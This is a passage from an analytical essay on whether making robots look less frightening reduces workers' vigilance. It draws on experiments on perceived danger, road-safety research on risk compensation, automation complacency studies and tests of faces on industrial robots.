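In the second experiment, 159 people rated new videos, including one of a robot arm feeding someone with a fork. The researchers had cut the questionnaire to 12 questions, three from each group. In the model that best fitted the answers, all 12 questions reflect an overall sense of danger, and each group also reflects something separate. A model with only the overall sense of danger fitted clearly worse, which suggests that alertness is partly distinct from fear.

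The third experiment tested whether the scale could predict how people rank robots. One group of 104 people ranked three videos by danger, and another group of 124 ranked them by safety. The new scale predicted both rankings better than Godspeed did. This makes it a better measure of people's judgments, but the experiment did not compare those judgments with injury rates or collision force.

Only the fourth experiment put people in a room with a robot. Twenty-one participants watched Spot, the robot from the corridor experiment, take a screwdriver from a pegboard, walk towards them and drop it about a metre in front of them. Spot walked at 0.5 m/s in one trial and 2 m/s in the other. The average danger score was 2.09 for the slow walk and 2.37 for the fast one, a small difference but larger than chance would easily explain.

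The faster walk gave Spot sixteen times the kinetic energy, so the scores at least moved in the right direction. But the hazard was close to zero in both trials. Spot started four metres away and could travel no more than three, a timer would halt it if it walked too long, and someone held an emergency stop. The researchers had told participants about these safeguards. People still found the faster robot more dangerous, which suggests that they were responding to its speed as a sign of danger, even though it made almost no difference to their risk here.

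Perceived danger also depends on the observer. People who disliked the idea of robots touching them or being near them gave higher danger ratings. The correlation was 0.38 in the first experiment, 0.55 in the second, and 0.24 and 0.23 in the two parts of the third. Two people can therefore watch the same robot do the same thing and feel different levels of fear, and at most one of them can have a level of fear that matches the danger.

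### Would less fear mean less vigilance?

The correlation of 0.75 can't show what happens when a designer lowers fear, though it seems to support the critics' third premise, that less fear means less care. All but 21 of the 748 people in the four experiments imagined themselves in somebody else's place and predicted how alert they would be, and they may have predicted wrongly. The people who met Spot only rated their own alertness afterwards, and the researchers did not measure where they looked or how quickly they could have moved away.

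The two ratings may also have risen together because both depend on how dangerous the robot seems. An arm that flips a person upside down would make most viewers both nervous and alert. But someone who felt less nervous about that arm might still watch it just as closely. In the first experiment each person saw only one video, so the correlation mixes differences between robots with differences between people. Some of the correlation may come from people who choose high numbers for every question.

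Adding a smiling face to a robot might make it seem less dangerous, so that people feel calmer and see less need to watch it. The face might also only make people less nervous, leaving them as alert as before. The correlation fits either possibility. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the face while keeping the hazard the same, then measure how often people look at the blade.

Research on balance suggests that the second possibility is at least realistic. Ellmers studied older adults whose balance was threatened, using a theory that conscious fear and automatic reactions to threat may have different mechanisms. The behaviours linked to conscious fear were distinct from the automatic ones. If people react to robots similarly, a friendly face could reduce felt fear without removing every protective reaction. It might still remove some, because certain behaviours did accompany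 felt fear, and because a threat to balance is a much older kind of danger than a robot arm.

### Where fear misfires

A robot's appearance can make people fear it too much or too little. *I, Robot* (Müller, Gao, Nijssen and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies in which 55, 60 and 67 young people, mostly women aged about 19, rated pictures of robots. Some robots were plainly mechanical, some were humanoids with a head, arms and legs, and some were androids that viewers could hardly tell from real people.

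Participants felt that more humanlike robots blurred the line between humans and machines, and those who felt this more strongly also saw the robots as more damaging. A robot's appearance had a fairly consistent effect, although one comparison between mechanical and humanoid robots did not show this effect in the third study. Whether people thought a robot could think or feel had less consistent effects.

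The paper's title refers to the "perceived danger" of robots, but the researchers asked participants about damage to humans and their identity rather than physical injury, with statements such as "I get the feeling that the robot could damage relations between people". Critics who want to keep fear as a warning of physical harm can't count this unease as useful. Giving a robot a more mechanical face would reduce the unease without making the robot heavier, faster or sharper.

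A robot can also be eerie without looking very human. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of reactions to the abuse of robots, people found a robot called Two-Foot eerier than both the less humanlike Spider and the more humanlike Unitree. This fits the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, which predicts that people feel uneasy about a figure that looks almost, but not quite, human. But the abuse of Two-Foot made people angrier than the abuse of Spider (4.19 against 3.04). Eeriness therefore doesn't necessarily make people hostile to a robot, and it is a poor measure of danger.

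The effect of a humanlike look also depends on the audience. The Robot Report describes experiments at the university in Jena, Germany, where 30 people aged around 70 and 30 aged around 20 watched videos of robots. The older people preferred the more humanlike robots and were far less anxious about them than some developers had assumed. This is compatible with the work of Müller and colleagues, since people can like a robot and still think it threatens human identity. A designer who tested a care robot only on students could easily misjudge how its future users would feel about it.

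People ought to respond to a robot's size, since larger robots are usually heavier. In *Power-posing robots*, Stein found that size had no notable effect on how threatening people rated depictions of Nao, a small humanoid robot. Changing its posture made it seem more dominant or competent, but not more threatening. Yet in person, people let Nao come closer than a much taller robot. Size may matter more when the robot is present, or people may keep their distance from a tall robot without consciously judging it to be a threat, a kind of caution that questionnaires about pictures would miss.

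The more serious errors occur when a danger causes no alarm. An arm that has stopped to wait for a part looks harmless, but it may restart as soon as a sensor detects one. A 1 in 500 chance that it moves while the worker is reaching across it would be twenty times her threshold for staying back, yet no movement or noise warns her before it starts. The Finnish finding that most robot accidents involved an unexpected movement is consistent with this, although it doesn't show how the injured workers felt beforehand.

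Slow clamping may cause a similar problem. A gripper that closes at a few centimetres per second doesn't resemble an attack, and slow motion helps people feel safe. By the time the pressure hurts, a worker's fingers may already be trapped. For good ethical reasons, none of the experiments here clamped anyone's hand or restarted a robot without warning, so this is an inference from the cues people do respond to. It suggests that employers who rely on fear would protect workers least against some of the most serious hazards.

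### Does familiarity make people feel safer?

People's feelings about a robot can also change while the robot stays the same. *Integrating Perceptions* tested this with 61 participants and a wheeled robot for evacuating casualties. Thirty-one played casualties, whom the robot picked up and carried, and 30 stood by and watched. The robot drove at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 m/s, and everyone experienced each speed twice.

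The researchers expected people to feel safer the second time, but they reported that perceived safety fell slightly among the casualties, from 0.88 to 0.83, and stayed at 0.94 among the bystanders. They warned against assuming that repeated exposure always makes people more comfortable.

But those figures aren't ratings. They come from an index that combines the robot's distance and speed with a number for each person, ρ, which the researchers estimated from that person's answers. In simplified form,

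index = ((*d* − *s* − *d*min) / (*d*max − *d*min))^ρ,

where *d* is the distance to the robot, *s* is the distance it needs to stop, and *d*min and *d*max are the limits of the range, for example 0.46 and 3.7 metres. If the robot is halfway through that range after allowing for stopping, a person with a ρ of 1 gets an index of 0.5. A person with a ρ of 0.29, the average for casualties, gets about 0.82, because a low ρ stands for someone who is comfortable with a close robot.

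The casualties' own safety ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 on a five-point scale, while the bystanders' hardly changed, from 4.29 to 4.30. The researchers appear to have estimated a single ρ for each person across the trials. If so, a change in the index between the first and second trial would reflect a change in how the robot approached, not in how safe the person felt. The study is therefore weak evidence that familiarity made anyone feel less safe. The ratings suggest that the casualties, who were in closest contact with the robot, felt safer after one more ride at each speed.

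That could be reasonable learning, since someone who has never ridden on a robot may expect a much rougher journey. But a few harmless encounters are very weak evidence about rare accidents. If the chance of injury in each encounter is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* encounters unharmed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even if *p* were 3 in 1,000, thirty times the threshold at which a worker ought to step back, she would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 encounters unharmed.

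She would need about 30,000 harmless encounters to be similarly confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000. At 100 a shift, that would take 300 shifts, and she will probably feel at ease long before then. Her employer can get better evidence sooner by testing how reliably the arm stops and collecting accident records from many identical machines.

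## Do people take more risks around a machine that feels safer?

A worker's fear may make her careful even if it is a poor guide to how dangerous a robot arm is. Critics of less frightening robots assume that people who feel less fear take less care, and road-safety researchers have argued about a similar idea since at least 1938. Gibson and Crooks wrote that year that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn that they could stop sooner and would leave smaller gaps (quoted in Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*).

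In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund describes risk compensation as the theory that people "use up" added safety by taking more risks. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that this sometimes happens, but they disagree about how much of the added safety people use up and in which circumstances.

### Three theories of compensation

In 1975 Peltzman described driving as a trade-off. Someone who drives faster arrives sooner but is more likely to die. A seat belt or a padded dashboard lowers the risk at any given speed, so going faster adds less risk than before, and drivers speed up. They can do this without any false belief about the car, and they may still end up safer than they were. The theory doesn't predict how much of the added safety they will give up.

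Peltzman looked at American road deaths from 1947 to 1972, a period in which new safety rules for cars took effect. He concluded that the rules had not lowered the death rate and that some of the deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. Crandall and Graham later extended the data to 1981. They also found signs that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks, but the effect was far too small to cancel the fall in deaths among people inside cars.

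The 1982 version of Wilde's model goes further. In it, each person has a target level of risk they will accept and keeps comparing it with the risk they perceive. When drivers perceive less risk than their target, they drive less carefully until the two match again. Under this model, a safety device has no lasting effect unless it also changes the target.

The standard example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Road deaths fell sharply straight after, supposedly because drivers felt in more danger and took more care, but accident rates returned to their old level within a year. Because the effect was so brief, it would be a weak reason to keep a robot frightening throughout its working life, though critics of comfortable robots could cite it as a case where alarm protected people.

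Wilde's theory is hard to test. As Elvik objected, it doesn't explain how people set their target level of risk or how researchers could measure it. If accidents fall permanently after a new safety measure, a supporter can reply that the target must have changed.

Peltzman's and Wilde's models both start with a device that protects people. Klebelsberg's model also covers changes that only reassure them. He distinguished objective safety from subjective safety, which is how safe people feel, and argued that accidents increase when subjective safety rises more than objective safety. Critics make almost the same argument about adding a smiling face to an otherwise unchanged robot arm.

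### Brakes, skid courses and painted crossings

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. In the early 1980s researchers gave some Munich taxi drivers cars with these brakes and others cars without them. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that they assigned the drivers at random, so cautious or reckless drivers could not choose one kind of car. One forecast for Germany was 10 to 15 per cent fewer severe crashes if every car had the brakes. In Munich, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

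The drivers with the new brakes went faster, took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. The researchers identified six ways drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Taxi drivers in Oslo behaved similarly. Those with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. At 80 km/h, the difference is about 13 metres.

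The brakes could have reduced harm without changing the number of accidents. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) points out that the extra crashes in Munich seemed milder than the ones the brakes had prevented, so total harm probably fell, though by less than engineers had expected. But Vrolix describes a further year of data from the same company in which severity did not differ either. In American crash data, an apparent increase in single-car crashes almost completely offset the advantage of anti-lock brakes, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency.

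Skid training is a closer parallel to a reassuring robot, because it can increase drivers' confidence more than their skill. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, found that a Norwegian course on slippery surfaces raised new drivers' accident risk for a couple of years, though only among men. A course on driving in the dark lowered accident risk, so extra training did not make men reckless in general. Christensen and Glad (1996) studied a slippery-road course for heavy-vehicle drivers in three ways. All three pointed to a higher risk after the course, but only one increase was statistically significant.

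Results from Finland are less worrying. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply decrease safety* reports a survey sent to 41,000 new drivers, half of whom had got their licences just before skid training became compulsory in 1990. About three quarters replied, and the survey found that the training had no effect on accidents on slippery roads. International Fleet World, a trade magazine, mentions a Finnish course that did increase crashes, which is hard to reconcile with this survey. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, concludes in *What is the effect of skid courses?* that short courses on getting out of a skid don't work, and may do harm if drivers rely too much on the skills they think they have.

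A painted pedestrian crossing may be the closest parallel to a robot's smiling face, since paint does nothing to stop a car. In 1972 Herms compared 400 marked crossings with 400 unmarked ones over five years. Cars hit 177 pedestrians at the marked crossings and 31 at the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, which explains much of the difference, but each pedestrian was still about twice as likely to be hit there. Science Serving Society attributes this to pedestrians feeling safer than drivers' behaviour justified. Another possible reason is that towns paint crossings where the traffic is worst. Herms did not choose at random which crossings to paint, so his result is weaker evidence than the Munich experiment.

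### Seat belts

Seat belts provide the best evidence against Wilde's claim that people offset all of the added safety by taking more risks. A belt reduces a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a crash by about 40 to 50 per cent. If drivers fully compensated, belt laws would have saved no drivers' lives. Harvey and Durbin examined British casualties from 1969 to 1984 and found that the 1983 belt law had reduced casualties among car drivers by 23 per cent. Evans and Graham analysed 50 American states and also found benefits close to what engineers had predicted, so they rejected Wilde's theory.

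Smaller amounts of compensation are harder to rule out. Harvey and Durbin also found that deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists, as one would expect if belted drivers took less care. They were cautious about the cause, because other things could also have changed. In a Dutch experiment on a 105 km motorway route, people who did not normally wear belts drove faster when Janssen made them wear one. But on a test track, other researchers saw no consistent change in speed when drivers put their belts on or took them off.

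Science Serving Society puts all this into one number, *f*, which measures how people's behaviour changes the effect of a safety measure:

actual improvement = (1 + *f*) × improvement expected if nobody changes their behaviour.

If *f* is 0, people behave as before. If it is −1, they take enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit, and if it is below −1, the measure does harm. For seat-belt laws, the estimate lies between −0.1 and 0.2. A value of −0.1 would reduce an expected 20 per cent fall in deaths to 18 per cent. A positive value would mean that wearing a belt makes people slightly more careful, perhaps because fastening it reminds them they could crash.

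Other safety measures may also encourage care. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which people who wore masks outdoors, where no rule required it, kept further away from others than people without masks. This may be because cautious people do both. A comparison of delivery drivers at two stores is more informative. Drivers at one store helped to set a goal of stopping completely at 80 per cent of intersections, while managers set the goal at the other. Both groups met it, but the drivers who had helped to set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more.

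### Counting the injuries

Whether compensation leaves a worker worse off depends on three quantities:

expected injury = exposures × contacts per exposure × harm per contact.

For the worker at the bench, an exposure might be one reach past the arm. Suppose she makes 40,000 reaches a year, the arm touches her once in every 10,000 reaches, and she loses an average of 60 minutes of work each time it does. She can then expect to lose 240 minutes a year. In the table, "less care" means that she reaches past the arm 30 per cent more often and is 30 per cent more likely to be touched each time.

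| | Reaches a year | Contacts per 10,000 reaches | Minutes lost per contact | Minutes lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original arm | 40,000 | 1 | 60 | 240 |
| Slower arm, same care | 40,000 | 1 | 30 | 120 |
| Slower arm, less care | 52,000 | 1.3 | 30 | 203 |
| Smiling face, less care | 52,000 | 1.3 | 60 | 406 |

With the slower arm, her contacts rise by 69 per cent, less than the doubling that would cancel the benefit. She uses up most of the added safety, with an *f* of about −0.69, but is still better off than with the original arm. With the face, the same change in behaviour means she loses an extra 166 minutes a year. The formula for *f* can't express that loss because it multiplies an expected improvement of zero, which gives zero however careless she becomes.

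Real arms usually have more than one hazard, which lowers the break-even point. Suppose half of the original 240 minutes came from blows and half from cuts, and slowing the arm halves the harm from each blow but doesn't change the cuts. If the worker takes the same care as before, she now loses 60 minutes to blows and 120 to cuts. Her contacts then need to rise by only a third to bring the total back to 240. This leaves out the extra time that slow motion gives her to pull her hand away. Still, an engineer who knows that the arm's blows are half as harmful can't conclude that the worker could make contact twice as often before losing as much time as she did originally.

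The sum also doesn't account for who gets hurt. A driver who drives faster because he is wearing a seat belt puts much of the extra risk on pedestrians and cyclists. The worker who leans towards the blade mostly risks her own hand, which gives her a stronger reason to stay careful. That reason disappears if she sets the speed of a robot arm that a colleague works beside.

### Would a worker at a cobot compensate?

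Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging whether a safety measure will lead people to take more risks. As Vrolix summarises them, people have to notice the measure, it has to affect them, they need a motive to behave differently, and they must be free to do so. If one condition is clearly not met, the measure is unlikely to make people take more risks.

Unlike a slower arm, rounded corners or a face, a limit on the arm's force is invisible to the worker, so she won't take more risks because of it unless someone tells her about it or the arm bumps into her. This is a difficulty for employers, because explaining the limit honestly helps her judge the danger more accurately but also gives her a reason to be less careful.

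The second condition includes effects on how people feel as well as on the task itself. Slower motion makes her calmer and also lets her brush away scraps between two cuts, which she couldn't do when the arm was fast. A face can only change how she feels. This difference may matter because Lund and O'Neill suggested that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent crashes, such as better brakes, than for measures that make crashes less harmful. A driver notices better brakes at every junction but gets no feedback from an airbag until a crash.

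An experiment by Evans and Herman shows how precisely people can use this kind of feedback. They asked drivers in a stationary car to judge the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming one. When the car could accelerate faster, the drivers had an extra half second of safety margin, but they used up about three quarters of it by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. A worker who reaches between the strokes of a slower robot arm faces much the same choice and might also use up most of the extra time, though she would still have a little more than before.

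The worker's motive for leaning in early depends on the job. If she has to clear scraps by hand and the firm pays her by the piece, leaning in early saves time and earns her more money. If the arm sets the pace and she would only have to wait for the next part, she gains nothing. A fixed guard or a scanner that stops the arm also leaves her little freedom to change how she behaves. A friendly face on an arm behind a guard is therefore unlikely to lead to injuries.

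These conditions explain why Munich's taxi drivers compensated so much. They noticed the brakes, felt the difference, could save time, and drove without supervision. The conditions are less useful for predicting the effect of a robot's smile. The worker would notice it, and she already has the motive and the freedom to lean in, but the smile gives her no evidence that she can do so safely. Researchers would have to test people with robots to find out whether it changes what she does.

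### The robot dog that crouched

The corridor experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues comes close to such a test. Spot had the same top speed and tried to keep the same distance from obstacles whether it walked tall or crouched. The researchers expected people to pass closer to the crouching robot, get past it sooner and go first more often at a crossing. Trackers recorded the positions of the robot and the 21 participants ten times a second.

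The average distance people kept from the robot differed by only 0.008, presumably in metres, between the tall and crouching postures. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 2 cm either way, so people probably kept no more than about 3 cm further from the tall robot than from the crouching one. That is a fairly precise null result for a study of this size, because each person walked past the robot 16 times in the corridor. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger, since the analysis did not allow for the effect of posture varying from person to person.

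The other two measures are less conclusive. People took about 0.2 seconds longer to reach the closest point with the tall robot. The researchers had predicted a difference in this direction, but one of this size could still be chance (*p* = 0.07). People reached the crossing before the robot in 81.5 per cent of trials. Posture made no detectable difference to this figure, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a change of around ten percentage points.

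The result is evidence against a large change in how much room people leave, at least in a narrow corridor with a slow robot. It doesn't show that they were equally careful in other ways. One participant felt more need to walk sideways past the tall robot, for fear of touching it with a swinging arm. A tracker on the lower back would hardly register whether people kept their arms in, which is the precaution that would matter near a blade.

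The participants' comments also partly support the critics. One person assumed that the crouching robot was more cautious and would detect them in time. The posture did not improve the robot's ability to detect people, so its appearance had given this person a false belief about its abilities. But the crouch, though designed to reassure people, can evidently make some of them wary. Another participant thought it resembled an animal stalking its prey and did not expect the robot to move out of the way.

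People let the drone with a face and a greeting voice come closer than a plain one, which is evidence on the other side, though the drone's guard may have made some of that closeness reasonable. They could choose how near to let the drone come, while people in the narrow corridor had little choice. Hedlund's fourth condition, freedom to change, could explain why distance shrank in the drone experiment but not in the corridor experiment.

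### Automation and risk in a balloon game

Risk-taking may depend on how a machine works as well as on how it looks. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested this with a computer game instead of a robot. Players earned a little money each time they pumped a balloon on the screen, but if it burst, they lost everything they had earned on it. The researchers measured risk-taking by the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

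In the first experiment, 55 students pumped some balloons by hand and let the computer pump others until they told it to stop. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. Chen and Zhang conclude that automation reduced risk-taking. But the computer added a pump every 0.3 seconds, so anyone who hesitated got a pump they didn't want, and the students may simply have stopped early to avoid that. The number of burst balloons also fell, but the published spread of those figures is impossibly large for a game of 60 balloons, so that result is best ignored.

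The second experiment avoided the timing problem by having the computer do the pumping every time and varying how much the 43 players controlled the start. They averaged 20.5 pumps when the computer started by itself, 21.2 when they had to press a given key within two seconds, and 21.7 when they could choose the moment. They also felt more in control at each step. Letting them choose the key as well made them feel still more in control but had no detectable effect on their risk-taking. The feeling of control may therefore explain only part of the pattern, and the averages differed by little more than one pump.

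In the third experiment, 51 players sometimes saw a warning when a balloon was about half full. They knew beforehand whether the chance of a warning was 20, 50 or 80 per cent, which the researchers call low, medium and high reliability. The average number of pumps rose with reliability, from 32.5 to 34.6 to 37.4, but the number of burst balloons did not increase significantly.

Higher reliability did lead to more risk-taking as the researchers defined it, but it may not have made anyone careless. The warning came at 45 to 55 per cent of a balloon's capacity, so if it appeared at the 30th pump, the balloon would burst between about the 55th and the 67th. A player who had worked this out could safely pump another 20 times. Players were also rather cautious to begin with. The balloons burst at random between the 20th and the 80th pump, so a player who never saw a warning would earn the most,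 on average, by stopping at about 40.

A worker who reaches past an arm because its warning lamp is off is being similarly sensible, as long as the lamp is reliable. The game is less useful for judging the effect of a smiling face, because Chen and Zhang did not measure fear and nothing in the game could hurt anyone. It is more relevant to designs that give people control, such as the worn robotic arms that followed each wearer's own rules. Those rules made people calmer and might also lead them to take slightly more risks.

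### What a direct test would need to measure

The most convincing test would count injuries, but injuries are too rare. If an arm touches a worker once in 10,000 reaches, researchers would need about 235,000 reaches beside each version of the arm to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in that rate. At 200 reaches a shift, that is nearly 1,200 shifts per version. To detect a 10 per cent rise, they would need more than 16 million reaches. A rise that small would still matter if the robot had only been given a smiling face, because any increase in contacts is a loss. It would matter less for a slower arm that halves the harm, because most of that benefit would remain.

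Researchers therefore have to measure what people do before an injury could happen. They could give two groups the same robot arm with a harmless dummy blade, and add a friendly face to the arm for only one group. Motion trackers on people's hands, not the waist, would record how close they came to the blade, and eye trackers would record how often they looked at it. After about an hour, the arm would make an unexpected but harmless movement, and the researchers would time how quickly people pulled their hands away.

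Researchers would have to interpret the measures together. If the group with the face felt calmer, glanced at the blade less often and pulled away just as quickly from the same distance, the critics' third premise would be false for that design. If their hands were closer and they reacted later, the face would have made them less safe, even if they found it pleasant. A third group with a slower arm and no face would help to show whether people come closer only when it is safer to do so.

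## Do people stop checking robots that are reliable or look friendly?

People can become less careful around a robot without choosing to take more risks. The worker who stopped inspecting the arm's cuts after a thousand good ones probably never decided that spoiled parts were acceptable. Research on automation, much of it about aircraft cockpits, suggests that this automation complacency arises because the machine nearly always works and the person has something else to do. Critics of comfortable robots, by contrast, worry that a friendly look encourages it.

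### How a run of successes draws attention away

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system for failures, either as their only task or alongside other work. They described their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that people with other work were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

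In that experiment, reliability made people complacent only when something else competed for their attention. The worker at the bench has to watch the arm and clear away scraps. Scraps pile up where she can see them if she neglects them, but on most days nothing happens if she neglects the arm. Each uneventful glance at the arm takes a moment and seems to gain her nothing, so she gradually gives more of her attention to the scraps and notices late, or not at all, when the arm fails.

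Studies of eye movements broadly support this account. Merritt and colleagues describe experiments in which operators who missed failures had looked less at the part of the display that showed the automated process. But two other teams moved that part of the display to the centre of the screen, and complacency persisted. So making a machine easy to see may not be enough to make people attend to it.

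In another experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but they still caught fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both novices and experts become complacent about automation and that simple practice does not cure it. They also found automation bias in both groups, which is the tendency to follow a decision aid's wrong advice or to do nothing because the aid gave no warning. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, so a sign telling workers to watch a robot arm would probably do little.

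According to Wickens, Clegg and colleagues in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. For example, a lamp that shows green just before a robot's arm swings gives wrong advice. If a warning lamp fails to light, the advice is missing, and only someone who is still watching the arm will notice in time.

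Complacency doesn't require trust. Merritt and colleagues point out that a heavy workload can draw operators' attention away from a machine they trust very little. The worker could dislike the arm and expect it to fail one day, but still stop watching it because she is behind on the scraps. If so, keeping her a little afraid of the arm might not make her watch it.

### When is it a mistake to check less?

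Checking less is not always careless, and Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged that it may be rational to pay less attention to a very reliable machine. Some researchers infer complacency only when somebody misses a failure. Merritt and colleagues consider this somewhat circular, because it defines complacency partly by the missed failures that complacency is supposed to explain. Other researchers compare how often people check with how often they should.

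How often people should check a robot depends on how much harm a missed failure does. Suppose the worker takes 10 seconds to inspect a part and 20 minutes to rework a spoiled one. If an inspection always reveals the fault, inspecting every part saves time only if the arm spoils more than 1 in 120. If it spoils 1 in 1,000, she would spend nearly three hours inspecting a thousand parts to save 20 minutes of rework, so she is right to check less.

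Now suppose she spends the 10 seconds checking a guard that should close over the blade after each cut, and that if she misses a failure, she will be injured and lose 10,000 minutes of work. This check is worthwhile whenever the guard fails more than once in 60,000 cuts. If the guard also fails 1 time in 1,000, she should check it after every cut.

After a long run of good cuts, a worker can therefore reasonably stop inspecting the parts, but not the guard. The two checks feel much the same, though, and both nearly always find nothing wrong, so a worker who stops inspecting the parts may get into the habit of skipping the guard check too.

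People's general attitudes to checking may matter as much as their trust in machines. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how they felt about monitoring automation when busy, and how often they would check it in imagined situations. People who thought monitoring was less important said they would check less often (the correlation was 0.42 in size), and this attitude predicted their answers better than a general tendency to trust machines could alone. But the survey didn't test how often people actually checked, and people who believe in checking may still forget to do it.

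### Five defects that the robot missed

The most direct evidence with a physical robot comes from *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), in which 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and bad soldering. Some worked alone. The others checked boards after Panda, an industrial robot arm, appeared to inspect them and put red marks around the defects. The researchers had decided in advance what the robot would mark.

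The researchers told the students to look for defects that the robot missed and to remove any wrong marks. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each board each student examined. The 320 pictures contained 96 defects. Panda marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed 5 of the 24 in the last quarter.

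People who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and people who followed the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each picture and sped up at a similar rate, from roughly 19 seconds a picture to 11 by the end. Both groups also reported similar levels of effort and responsibility.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group kept searching but took in less of what they saw. They compare this with an earlier experiment in which people called up the information they needed to catch an assistance system's error, but missed the error and did not know afterwards what the information was. Airline pilots have likewise looked at the display showing the autopilot's active mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

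If this explanation is right, it is harder to measure vigilance by tracking people's eyes. Workers may notice everything that matters with fewer glances at the blade, or miss it all despite looking on schedule. Researchers also need to test whether people detect a change.

The result is not very secure. Its *p*-value of 0.029 is consistent only with a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Scores also varied much more among people who worked with the robot, so some probably stayed alert while others missed most of the five.

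The cause is uncertain too. The researchers designed the experiment to study social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone. Cymek and Manzey had found something similar in pairs of people who checked chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less over time and missed more. So a reliable partner, human or machine, may be enough to make people check less. But in an earlier test, people who filled gift bags with a robot were as productive and accurate as when they worked alone.

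People may instead have learned from the red marks to expect a mark wherever there was a defect. Separating these explanations would require a third group that saw the same marks but believed they came from ordinary software or another person.

### Does the pair still do better?

The robot had already found most of the defects, so the drop from 4.23 to 3.30 is not a strong argument against using it. People working alone detected about 80 per cent of the 96 defects across the whole session, so they missed about 19. The other figures in the table are calculated from the number of defects the robot marked and the share of the remaining five that people found.

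| Who inspects the boards | Defects missed out of 96 |
|---|---|
| A person alone | 19 |
| The robot alone | 5 |
| The robot, then a person as attentive as those who worked alone | 0.8 |
| The robot, then a person as attentive as those who followed the robot | 1.7 |

The loss of attention roughly doubles the number of defects that get through, but a person and robot together still miss only about a tenth as many as a person alone. These estimates assume that people never removed a correct mark and that the five missed defects were as hard to spot as the rest. They also depend on the robot's 95 per cent success rate, which the researchers chose. A real inspection robot might do worse. It might also miss the faint scratches that people find hardest to see, in which case the person would catch fewer of its mistakes.

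More generally, if the robot finds a share *r* of the defects and the person finds a share *c* of those the robot misses, the share that gets past both is

(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

With *c* at 0.66, as in the experiment, the pair does better than a person who misses 20 per cent of the faults alone if the robot finds more than about 41 per cent. Even if the person stopped looking altogether, a robot that found more than 80 per cent would do better than that person alone. Complacency matters a great deal to anyone who buys a faulty board, but it would have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of a good robot.

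The same reasoning applies to a scanner that stops the robot arm at the bench. Suppose the worker notices 80 per cent of dangerous movements in time to pull back, and the scanner stops 95 per cent of them. If the two fail independently, 1 dangerous movement in 100 gets past both. If the scanner makes her so complacent that she notices only half, 2.5 in 100 get past both, still far fewer than the 20 in 100 with no scanner. A smiling face stops none of them, so *r* is zero, and if it made her equally complacent, 50 in 100 would get past her.

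However, averages can hide days when a scanner has been knocked out of position and may fail on every movement until a technician notices. On those days the worker depends entirely on her own attention, and a complacent worker misses 50 of every 100 dangerous movements instead of 20.

The circuit-board result is limited evidence about whether people would check a blade. Nobody in the experiment was in bodily danger, a partition separated people from the robot, and they faced no penalty for missing a defect. The researchers also did not vary how frightening the robot was. A person might check a blade more faithfully than a solder joint because the blade could cut her fingers. But pilots also risk injury, and investigators have named complacency as a contributing factor in several major aviation incidents.

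### Faces on industrial robots

Research on humanlike industrial robots gives little support to the claim that a face makes people trust a robot too much. Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021) tested Sawyer, a one-armed robot with a screen, with its animated eyes switched on or off. Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *The robot eyes don't have it*, report that the eyes improved neither people's performance nor their view of the robot. Onnasch and Hildebrandt's work points instead to a danger that has little to do with comfort: decorative eyes that don't match where the arm is going can distract people from their task.

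Pilacinski and colleagues ran their own test in virtual reality. Thirty-eight people took tools from a simulated Baxter, the two-armed robot from the clapping game, with and without eyes on its screen. They trusted the robot only 0.07 points more on a five-point scale when it had eyes. They also took longer to do the task when it had eyes, especially when it stood further away.

Participants' pupils were smaller with the robot that had eyes. The researchers took this as a sign that people were less comfortable, but it might also mean that the task took less mental effort. Moving the robot within reach of people made no difference to their trust, perhaps because they knew that a virtual arm could not hit them. The robot never failed, so the experiment can't show whether the eyes would have made people miss a failure.

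Where a robot is used may explain some of the disagreement with studies of social robots. A meta-analysis in *Science Robotics*, as summarised by the German science news service idw, found that humanlike features can help in areas such as care but may be useless or harmful in industry. A face that makes a care robot more welcome may therefore be unhelpful on a cutting arm, though not for the reason critics usually give.

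### Eyes that show where the arm will go

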